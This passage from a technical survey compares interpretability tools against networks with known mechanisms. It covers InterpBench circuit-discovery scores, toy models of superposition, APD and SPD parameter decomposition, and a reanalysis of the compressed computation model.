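| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
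| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Earlier tests, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. On InterpBench, ACDC does better than the node version of subnetwork probing, which is the best evidence that tests on known circuits can answer a question that tests on hand-found ones did not. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though. A node mask does not specify edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found whenever both its ends were, which will include some false edges. ACDC's small lead over the edge version is less certain, because five tools make ten pairs, and a standard correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. ACDC also did worse than every tool except plain EAP on a task that checks whether each word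 has an odd or even number of letters, and Gupta and colleagues do not know why.

Plain EAP's low score may be due more to the networks, whose gradients are unusually small, than to the tool. Small gradients do not handicap every gradient-based method, since EAP with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. Mueller and colleagues trained their own network of this kind to name which of two people received something. On that network, plain EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on the values used for ablation, and two versions with integrated gradients scored 0.71 and 0.81. So a ranking from one set of constructed networks may not hold even for another constructed network.

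*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests CircuitLasso on the 16 tasks. CircuitLasso records activations, uses linear regression to predict later components from earlier ones, and keeps only the strongest links, without ever intervening on the network. Its circuits were about as close to the true ones as those from both versions of EAP, and it used much less computation. Interventions may therefore be less necessary than most researchers assume, although InterpBench is probably easier than real networks for a method based on correlation. Gupta and colleagues note that strict training makes the unused components constant on the task's inputs, and a constant component cannot correlate with anything. Real networks contain many components that vary with the input but have nothing to do with the task.

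### How far to trust the recorded circuits

Gupta and colleagues trained the networks with interchange interventions and then checked them with other kinds of ablation. As expected, replacing a single node outside the circuit with its average had almost no effect. But on half of the 16 tasks, replacing at least one of these outside nodes with zero changed some of the outputs. The effect was largest on a task that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, where zeroing the median outside node changed 75% of outputs.

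Constants would explain much of the effect of zeroing nodes outside the recorded circuits. In the 3x + 2 example, setting B to zero removes the 2, although B carries no information about x. Most of the outside nodes with large effects had activations that varied little, but a few did not, and Gupta and colleagues could not explain the role of those few. They acknowledge that the recorded circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A tool that uses zero ablation will report these outside nodes and score lower as a result.

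Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the outside nodes at once with their averages. This preserves any constant contribution, so constants do not easily explain the resulting errors. On the classification tasks, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%. On the fraction program, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large margin for a number between 0 and 1. Replacing so many nodes together may have produced activations that never occur in the network's normal use. The outside nodes may also have been compensating for one another, which training would not have revealed because it replaced only one of them at a time.

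Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that networks could learn to use one node outside the circuit as a backup for another. They changed the strictness loss so that each outside node has a 50% chance of being replaced at any step. A backup is then unreliable because it may be replaced along with the node it backs up, and sometimes all the outside nodes are replaced at once. The 69 later InterpBench networks use this version.

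The change made for the later networks seems to have helped. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested ten of them by replacing everything outside the recorded circuit with values from other inputs, and the circuits alone gave the same answers as the full networks 97% to 100% of the time. The ten had to pass a compatibility check first, and the replacement values were not averages, so the results are only roughly comparable with those for the earlier networks. The test also exposed a problem with the recorded edges. InterpBench evaluates its circuits by keeping whole nodes, and a circuit with only the listed edges can lose contributions that the nodes make through unlisted edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* therefore kept every outgoing connection of each node. The problem matters for the comparison of the five tools, which scored them on edges.

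Whether a good reference circuit scores higher than worse circuits can depend on the choice of ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared the recorded circuit with altered versions of the same size in one of the ten networks, which swaps neighbouring items in a list. An altered circuit that behaved worse received a higher faithfulness score in about 1% of comparisons when ablation used values from other inputs, and in 72% when it used zeros.

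### Testing explanations of components

The programs specify what each component does, which a correct list of components leaves out. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used the programs to build a test of explanations. They traced each of the 163 components in the circuits of 84 InterpBench networks back to the line of RASP it carries out. They gave each component a short description and one of five labels, such as "aggregator" for one that combines information across positions. They left out the networks based on the GPT-2 circuit because a language model's training data could have included descriptions of that circuit.

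The explainers were agents based on four language models. Each agent received the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It examined one component at a time, proposed a function for that component, and wrote code to test the proposal with ablations. The best agent at labeling components chose the right label for 79% of them, and the best at naming the whole task was right on 83% of tasks. Written descriptions of components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The failures came mostly from testing, where agents planned incomplete experiments or wrote code that did not run.

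The baseline for the label score is 44%, because an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components. The agents also saw examples of inputs and outputs, so they could have guessed some of the tasks without understanding the circuit. The component descriptions are therefore the most informative of the three measures.

### Several circuits in one network

The circuits in these networks are very small. The ones Khan and colleagues labelled average 1.94 components, and 120 of the 163 components are MLP layers. Many of the programs, such as the one that squares every number, need only a lookup table applied to each token separately. When Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the networks available in 2024, they judged that some did not work as intended and others had only memorised their answers. They considered five tasks the most robust, including the fraction program.

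Each network also does only one task, so it has too few features for a fair test of sparse autoencoders. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to fix this by training several known circuits into one network, with different circuits using the same MLP layer. The four tasks were checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing any token that has appeared before. A token at the start of the input specifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. They hoped that sharing the layer would lead its neurons to respond to several unrelated things, as neurons in language models do, without anyone designing the overlap.

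Combining tasks complicates the interventions. If an intervention takes the task token from a bracket example and everything else from a letter example, the network has to check whether the letters balance, which the bracket program doesn't define. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced the invalid letters with random brackets. This keeps the known circuit well defined, but it adds an arbitrary rule that the network has to learn.

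They released the networks but ran out of time to check whether the neurons responded to several things, or to train any sparse autoencoders. They also saw that, even with more time, a failure would be hard to interpret. If an autoencoder didn't find the expected features, the autoencoder might be bad, or the training might have produced a network that represents the tasks in an unexpected way. Strict training controls which components matter and what information they pass on, but not the directions in which a component stores that information, which are what an autoencoder is supposed to recover.

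*Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents 35 models with known units but no known program. They were trained on ordinary text, and their MLP layers have exactly K active neurons on each pass. The output of such a layer is a sum of K known vectors, which is the kind of sum a sparse autoencoder tries to recover, so researchers can compare the autoencoder's learned dictionary with the neurons. Unlike compiled programs, the models handle natural language. Snapshots from every tenth of training are also available. The models can show whether a tool finds the right units, but they come with no reference answer for what each neuron represents or how neurons in different layers work together.

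## Small trained models of superposition

Small models of superposition have known feature directions, unlike networks trained to follow a program. The researcher chooses the features, ordinary training sets a direction for each, and anyone can read the directions from the weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) introduced the standard model, whose best-known version has only 15 trainable parameters.

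### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. In a real network a feature might be a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a particular person, but here the numbers are random. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then rebuild x from it:

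h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrix W has one column, Wᵢ, for each feature, which is the feature's direction in the m-dimensional space of activations. When several features are active, h is the sum of their columns, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To rebuild feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ (the bias), and applies the ReLU.

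Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the researcher assigns to each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network would gain nothing by storing more than m features. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a simplified form of the loss for the linear case:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features, because the length ‖Wᵢ‖ is about 1 for a stored feature and 0 for an ignored one. The second sum grows when columns overlap, because an active feature then produces a false signal in the output for another. In a linear network, these false signals cancel any gain from storing an extra feature. The ReLU removes negative false signals, so they add no error as long as only one feature is active. A negative bias can remove small positive ones too.

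Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of different importance, with m = 2. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions and left out the least important one. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions at the corners of a pentagon. Larger models, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20, behaved in much the same way, and their less important features began to share dimensions first.

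The pairs of opposite directions are the simplest case of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through an example with two features in one dimension, where each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The columns are 1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The network reconstructs the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both are correct unless the two features are active together, when h = 0 and both outputs are 0. The expected squared error is 2p². A network that stored one feature and always output 0 for the other would have an error of p, so sharing the dimension is better when p is below one half.

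The ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly when p is small. But the best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, so a researcher who tested this network with a linear probe might conclude that it stored both features badly.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that the five columns have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, and number them in order around the circle. The dot product of two columns is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for columns 144 degrees apart. Let every bias be −0.309, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. The network gives these outputs when the active features have strength 1:

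| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only feature 1 active, at strength 1, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours, features 2 and 5, receive 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two receive −0.809 − 0.309, which the ReLU turns into 0. Only the correct output is active, but it is too weak, and a lone feature with a strength below 0.309 produces an output of 0. Trained networks compensate with longer columns. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, a lone feature of strength 1 produces an output of 1, but one of strength 0.5 produces only 0.28.

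When two neighbouring features are active, each adds 0.309 to the other, which exactly offsets the bias. Features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart, so when both are active, each receives 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118 and its output is 0. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, which leaves 0.309 after the bias. The network therefore outputs 0 for both active features and a positive value for an inactive one. When all five features are active, their columns add up to zero. The hidden vector is then the same as for an empty input, so no method can distinguish the two inputs from that vector.

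Better placement of the columns would not remove this interference. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the total squared overlap of d unit vectors in m dimensions. For five vectors in a plane, the bound is 7.5, which is exactly the pentagon's total.

Sparsity matters because storing a feature helps the network whenever that feature occurs, but most of the interference arises only when features occur together. Suppose again that each feature is either 0 or 1, and is active 5% of the time. Exactly one feature is active on 20% of inputs, and two or more on only 2.3%. The pentagon's expected squared error, summed over the five outputs, is 0.04. A network that gave two features a dimension each and always output the average value for the other three would have an error of 0.14. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs. The pentagon's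 error is then 1.47, about twice the 0.75 of the network that stores only two features.

### The case for a common reference

This model meets several requirements for a reference computation unusually well. The features are its inputs, so the researcher knows what they are and exactly how strong each one is on every example. Ordinary training produced the weights that form the pentagon, whereas Tracr's compiler assigns each variable its own dimensions. The network has only ten weights and five biases, which leaves little room for hidden computation.

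The correct answer can be read directly from the weight matrix W. For a sparse autoencoder trained on h, the correct dictionary is the columns of W, and x shows when each entry should be active. For parameter decomposition, the correct parts are the same columns, each treated as a separate piece of the weight matrix. The network has no sequence of intermediate steps, so circuit discovery has almost nothing to find, and the model can test only the other two of the three families of tools.

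The network takes minutes to train. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main experiments with their own code before publication, and those at OpenAI found the results surprisingly easy to replicate. The Redwood researchers also found that the conditions under which superposition appears depend strongly on the activation function, so a shared reference would have to specify it, along with the sparsity and the importances.

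Sharing the trained weights would be safer still, because two laboratories following the same recipe could get different correct answers, although each could read its own from W. Training in two dimensions often gets stuck in a poor arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The best arrangement can also change abruptly. When one of the five features was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, it switched from the pentagon to two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature left out.

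The model has already influenced the tools researchers use. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as the result of verifying a hypothesis about features in this toy setting and then scaling it up into a practical tool. The model has also served as a direct test of parameter decomposition, with scores that let researchers compare two methods.

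### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and tried it first on this model. To see what the method should return, take the pentagon's weight matrix:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
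| Dimension 2 | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |

The correct decomposition has five components, each the same size as W. Each feature's component keeps that feature's column of W and has zeros everywhere else. The components add up to W. If only feature 2 is active, the network can run on that feature's component alone and give the same output. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition cannot find this decomposition because they return at most as many components as the rank of the matrix, which is two here.

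APD starts with a set of components, each as large as the whole network, and adjusts them during training. One loss penalises any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. Braun and colleagues call this match faithfulness, a stricter requirement than faithfulness in circuit discovery, which only concerns the network's behaviour.

The next steps make each input depend on few components. APD runs the original network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates, sums them, and runs the network again with only those weights. A second loss penalises any difference between the new output and the original. In practice, APD sets k for a whole batch of inputs, so that an input with several active features can use more components than an input with one.

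A third loss encourages each component to be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write in, so a component that holds a single column has rank 1. Rank is difficult to minimise directly, so APD penalises a related quantity computed from the singular values of the component's matrices. Together, the three losses favour components that add up to the network, are used only a few at a time, and each do one simple thing.

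Braun and colleagues tested APD on the model with five features in two dimensions (5-to-2) and on one with 40 features in ten dimensions (40-to-10). They matched each column of W to the component whose corresponding column had the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged these similarities and compared the lengths of the matched columns. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both measures. APD scored 0.998 for direction and 0.893 for length on the 5-to-2 model, and 0.996 and 0.935 on the 40-to-10 model. The components' columns therefore pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were too short.

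The pentagon suggests why. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the original network gives a false positive for feature 2. A network that uses only the components for features 1 and 3 lacks the second column, so it outputs all 0s instead. APD penalises this difference, even though the supposedly correct components produce it. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component therefore learned small parts of the others to reproduce the noise. They describe the single-column matrices as reasonable candidates for the ground truth. This wording seems right, because on some inputs those matrices give a cleaner output than the network does.

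The 5-to-2 model was harder for APD than the larger 40-to-10 model. APD was very brittle on it and worked only after a change to how it estimated importance, which did not help in other settings. Braun and colleagues attribute this brittleness to interference. Shi and colleagues' bound supports that explanation. If the columns have unit length, the bound implies a typical overlap between two directions of at least 0.61 in the 5-to-2 model (the square root of 7.5/20), but only 0.28 in the 40-to-10 model. A reference should probably include models of several sizes, because a smaller network is not always an easier test.

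### Stochastic parameter decomposition

APD has practical problems that would matter more in a large network. It stores many components as large as the network itself, its gradients are often poor estimates of what ablation would do, and the user has to guess k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these parts of the method. Their version, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces called subcomponents:

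W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, V, and writes along one direction, U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which is necessary if the network uses superposition. As in APD, a loss trains the subcomponents to add up to the original weights.

SPD then has to learn which subcomponents each input needs. Every subcomponent has its own very small network, which looks at how strongly the input activates that subcomponent and predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD tests the prediction by ablating the subcomponent by a random amount. It draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by

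g + (1 − g)r

If g = 1, this is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g = 0, it can be anything from 0 to 1, so a prediction of 0 is correct only if any degree of ablation is harmless. SPD ablates all the subcomponents together in this way, runs the network, and penalises any change in the output. It also uses a similar loss that ablates the subcomponents of one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.

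These losses alone would permit a useless solution in which every g is 1 and SPD never ablates anything, so another loss penalises large values of g. The subcomponents that keep a high importance should then be the ones the network needs on that input. For larger mechanisms, someone still has to group the subcomponents that work together, which was easy in the toy models because the right groups were known.

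SPD improved on both of APD's scores:

| Model | Method | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-to-2 | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5-to-2 | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40-to-10 | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40-to-10 | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD's main gain over APD is in the length of the pieces it recovers. APD's simplicity loss penalises the size of the weights, which conflicts with the requirement that the components add up to the network. SPD does not need that loss because its pieces have rank 1 from the start, and its penalty on g does not depend on their size. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD needed less tuning than APD and gave the same result with different random seeds.

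The scores match each column of W with the best component and ignore whatever else that component contains, so a method that returned W whole, as a single component, would score 1 for both direction and length without decomposing anything. Plots of the individual components rule this out for the 5-to-2 model, where each of the five large components corresponds to one column. SPD could not get perfect scores this way, because each of its pieces has rank 1 and cannot match two columns that point in different directions.

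Another problem in two dimensions is that high similarity can arise by chance. SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the 5-to-2 model. Among 20 random directions in a plane, the closest to any given column would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 on average, so APD's 0.998 and SPD's 1.000 are only slightly above chance. Random directions match much less closely in ten dimensions, which makes the 40-to-10 result better evidence. A random decomposition would be easy to report for comparison, as would a score for how much of each component lies outside its matched column.

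Bushnaq and colleagues also made the reference harder while keeping its answer known. They inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two uses of W:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

In the 5-to-2 model, the correct answer now has seven rank-1 pieces, five for the columns of W and two for I. The pieces of I need not follow any particular axes, but there should be only two. A method that keeps splitting a simple operation into finer pieces would return more. SPD found all seven and left its remaining subcomponents close to zero. APD failed on this model, even though both direction scores for the original version were near 1.

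### Storage and computation

The model's most obvious limitation is that it stores features but does almost nothing with them. It is trained to reproduce its input, and the ReLU only reduces interference. A language model also has to combine features into new ones, so a tool could pass this test and still fail to recover a computation.

Theoretical results give reasons to distinguish storing features from computing them. Shi and colleagues review results showing that the number of true-or-false features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width. For certain families of tasks, however, the number a network can compute grows at most roughly with the square of its width, under assumptions about its depth and parameters. An arrangement of features that works for storage may therefore be impossible for computation.

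Elhage and colleagues did build a version that computes. Its inputs range from −1 to 1, and it has to output the absolute value of each:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with 40 neurons could therefore compute the absolute values of 20 features this way, but the trained network had 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons responded to several, and when each feature was active only 0.1% of the time, all the neurons were highly mixed.

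"Toy Models of Superposition" explains how two features shared a neuron in one smaller case. The neuron took in the first feature with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of −½, then used output weights of ½ and 2 to restore the right sizes. As a result, the first feature interfered heavily with the second, but the second hardly interfered with the first. Another neuron suppressed the second output when the interference would have been positive. This mechanism explained most but not all of the unusual weights.

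The absolute-value network answers the objection well, but it gives up some of what made the original model attractive. Its outputs are known exactly, but researchers had to work out its mechanism by studying the weights, and the published account is incomplete. Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. also tested their methods on a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, where the right answer is even harder to determine.

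### Independent features and special geometry

In the standard version, features are active independently of one another. Real features rarely are. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, tend to appear in the same pictures. Elhage and colleagues trained models on correlated features and found that the models arranged them differently. The models tended to give features that always occurred together perpendicular directions, or to place them side by side if there were too few dimensions. They tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together.

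Correlations between features can have a large effect on which features overlap. When a network had to represent two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and the features within each set always occurred together, it learned almost perpendicular directions for the features within each set. All the substantial overlap was between the sets, so someone who tested a tool only on inputs from one set would see hardly any superposition. This is a reason to add correlated versions to a common reference. They take no more compute to train, and their answers can be read from W in the same way. The APD and SPD tests used independent features, so their scores don't show how well the methods would work on correlated ones.

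The regular shapes may be peculiar to the model as well. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, one of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and one in a pentagon scores 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5. The scores clustered at a few such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought this pattern might be too elegant to hold in real networks, and expected superposition itself to generalise better than its geometry.

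If these shapes turn out to be special, that matters little for a tool that makes no assumptions about them. But a tool might be good at finding five evenly spaced directions because they are evenly spaced. Varying the importance and frequency of the features would be a simple way to check for this, because it distorts the shapes.

### Whose features are they?

The model is useful as a reference because its designer knows the features, but the trained network may represent different ones. If features a and b always occur together and the network has room for only one direction, it stores their combination, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference between them. A tool that reports one combined feature then describes the network correctly, but a score based on the designer's list would penalize it for not reporting two.

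This can happen even when the features are independent. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension, without the bias. When both features were important and not very sparse, the best solution gave them nearly equal weights, about 1/√2 each, instead of opposite ones. The network then responds to a mixture of the two features, and its output doesn't distinguish between them. Elhage and colleagues had not realised that this could happen without correlation.

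The problem is visible in W, where merged features have columns that point the same way and ignored features have columns close to zero. Anyone who uses the model as a reference should therefore inspect W before scoring a tool, and correct the list of features if necessary. In the APD and SPD tests, where features were sparse (each active 5% of the time), the small model's five columns pointed in clearly different directions.

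Elhage and colleagues considered several general definitions of a feature and tentatively favoured a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. They avoided the need for a definition in their toy model by supplying the features as inputs. A tool's success on this model therefore cannot show that the tool's output in a language model corresponds to features in any deeper sense.

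### Too unlike a language model

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wanted a fast way to compare training techniques for sparse autoencoders, so it trained some on this model, but reported in a 2024 progress update that the model was "too toy to be an interesting proxy for language models". Results on the toy model changed sharply when the dictionary reached the true number of features, and the team had never seen such a clean change in a language model. The autoencoders also usually recovered the features perfectly without the special measures that real models tend to require, such as restarting dictionary entries that have stopped activating. Restarting entries did become necessary in some versions with many features per dimension, but the team was unsure how significant that was.

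The complaint is convincing for the team's intended use, since most autoencoders would get a perfect score. The team also tried compressed Tracr networks, the obvious alternative at the time. These were no better, and the team came to think that compressing them without changing the algorithm might be very difficult.

The same model was hard enough to separate a weaker parameter decomposition method from a stronger one. APD needed special treatment on five features and failed once Bushnaq and colleagues added an identity matrix, while SPD succeeded. The model can also still expose a sparse autoencoder that fails where most succeed. Elhage and colleagues defended toy models more ambitiously, arguing that related ones reproduce things seen in real networks, such as layers in which some neurons respond to one feature and others to many. This is some evidence that superposition occurs in both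 toy and real networks, but it doesn't make the toy model any harder for an autoencoder. Making it harder would require changing the data, for example by using thousands of features that differ in frequency and tend to occur together.

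## The compressed computation model and how its workings were misread

The standard model of superposition stores features but hardly computes with them, so Braun and colleagues also built a small network of 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 functions. They counted it among their toy settings with known "ground truth mechanisms", and both APD and its successor SPD appeared to recover those mechanisms. Later work showed that the network probably does something else, so it is a good test of whether designers know how their own toy model works.

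### Fifty neurons for 100 functions

The input is a list of 100 numbers. Most are zero, and the rest take random values between −1 and 1. For each number xᵢ, the network has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), so an input of 0.5 should give 1 and an input of −0.5 should give −0.5.

The network resembles one transformer layer without the attention. A fixed random matrix, W_E, gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. An MLP layer of 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its result back, and the network then reads each output along the direction of the matching input. A residual connection carries x past the MLP layer, so it seems that the layer only has to supply ReLU(x).

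A single neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so the simplest solution with 50 neurons is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. Braun and colleagues used this solution as their baseline, and the trained network had a lower error. It also spread each function over several neurons and used each neuron for several functions. Both findings suggested computation in superposition.

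Computation in superposition should depend heavily on the inputs being sparse, but Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended on sparsity less than it should. Their experiments were inconclusive, so they left open whether the network computed in superposition and used a separate name, "compressed computation". They chose a stream with 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the baseline at that width, while narrower streams caused more interference between inputs and made it perform worse.

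### What APD and SPD found

Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components because some stop activating during training. APD found components that each compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for one input, using roughly the same neurons as the original network. The researchers checked these components by ablating half of them at a time. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed them. The match was imperfect because some components also computed part of the function for a second input, and many were too weak.

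Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the same network. For W_in, the matrix that feeds the neurons, SPD returned 100 pieces, one per input, which matched APD's result. For W_out, the matrix that carries the neurons' results back to the stream, APD had returned about 100 pieces that roughly matched the inputs, but SPD returned 50 rank-1 pieces. These tended to be active together whatever the input was, which suggests that W_out is a single mechanism.

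Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were at first unsure whether APD's or SPD's decomposition of W_out was the ground truth. They chose SPD's because its pieces matched the network's weights more closely, did not mix in the work of a second input, and seemed to fit theoretical predictions that were still unpublished. They attributed APD's error to a poorly chosen k, the number of components it may use. But SPD also split W_out into about one piece per input when its penalty on causal importance was too high, although it then reproduced the network's output badly. The accepted answer for W_out therefore came largely from one of the tools the model was supposed to test.

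### The residual connection changes the task

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues worked out what the MLP layer really has to learn. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had helped design the original model. The reanalysis first appeared as a post of the same title in June 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues referred readers to it in a footnote.

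Let each row of W_E be the direction of one input, with length 1, and let m(x) be what the MLP layer adds to the 100 outputs. The network's output is then

W_E W_Eᵀx + m(x)

and the target is x + ReLU(x). If the directions were all at right angles, W_E W_Eᵀ would be the identity matrix I and the first term would be exactly x. Random directions are only nearly at right angles, so the first term also contains a little of every other input. To hit the target, the MLP layer has to produce

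m(x) = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ

Training the original network is therefore equivalent to training a plain 50-neuron layer on y = ReLU(x) + Mx. The matrix M has zeros on its diagonal, and each of its other entries is minus the dot product of two input directions. Suppose two directions have a dot product of 0.03 and only the first input is active, at strength 1. The residual connection correctly adds 1 to the first output but also adds 0.03 to the second. The MLP layer then has to add 1 to the first output and −0.03 to the second to cancel the error.

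In 1,000 dimensions a typical entry of M is only about 0.03, but the mixing affects the error enough to matter because each output receives a small contribution from each of 99 other inputs.

The baseline is easy to calculate when M is zero. An ignored function outputs 0 where it should output ReLU(x), and x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Its average squared error, counting only the times when its input is active, is

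½ ∫ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ × ⅓ = 1/6

with the integral running from −1 to 1. The 50 functions that the network computes perfectly have no error, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06, which looked like proof that it was computing more than 50 functions.

That comparison used the wrong task, because the figure of 0.0833 was calculated for M = 0 and the network was learning ReLU(x) + Mx. A naive solution that ignored the mixing would have an additional error of about 99/3,000, or 0.033, for a total of about 0.116. Mixing therefore increases the naive solution's error, although Bhagat and colleagues found that it improves the trained solution.

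### Removing the mixing removes the advantage

Bhagat and colleagues trained the plain layer with several versions of M. A matrix derived from a random embedding reproduced the original results. A completely random matrix gave a similar pattern, and a random symmetric one matched the original almost exactly. When M was zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network that computed all 100 functions in superposition should have beaten that figure without any mixing.

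Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the network needs the mixing only to discover a good way to compute 100 ReLUs, and could then do without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued its training on the clean task. The error returned to the naive level immediately, so the network had not learned a solution that worked on the clean task.

They also varied the strength of the mixing by drawing the entries of M at random, with standard deviations between 0 and 0.08, and training a network for each. The error fell as the standard deviation increased to about 0.03, and rose again when the mixing was much stronger. Braun and colleagues had chosen a stream of 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the baseline at that size. A stream of that size gives mixing of almost exactly this strength, so they may have selected a favourable level of noise without knowing it.

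Why extra noise should lower the error is less obvious. Part of the answer follows from writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The linear part of the target is then

(½I + M)x

If M is zero, this part is equally large in all 100 directions, and a layer with 50 neurons can transmit at most half of it. If M comes from a random embedding, this part grows in some directions and shrinks in others. The 50 directions where it is largest then contain about 87% of its total squared size, so a layer that transmits only those loses much less.

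The trained weights fit this account. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and write mostly within a 50-dimensional space where M has positive eigenvalues, the directions that M enlarges. The matrix W_out W_in preserved about 50 of M's main directions and strongly weakened the rest. Its entries also tracked those of M, apart from a constant added along the diagonal, where the ½I would appear.

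They then built a network from M alone, using a standard matrix factorisation without training. It beat 0.0833 at several noise levels but did not match the trained network, and its weights were less sparse. The original network is therefore still only partly understood, and the "probably" in their title seems fair. The evidence against computation in superposition is stronger than the evidence for any complete alternative.

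Bhagat and colleagues' results also explain the doubt about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, which hid the difference between two distinct solutions. Bhagat and colleagues found both by testing each network at many sparsity levels. Networks trained on sparse inputs treat all the functions alike. Those trained on dense inputs compute about half of the functions with a neuron each and add a constant offset to the rest.

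### A network that does compute in superposition

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repaired the model with two changes. They removed the residual connection, so that the target is exactly ReLU(x), and they trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. With only the first change, and still using squared error, the network learned half of the functions and ignored the rest.

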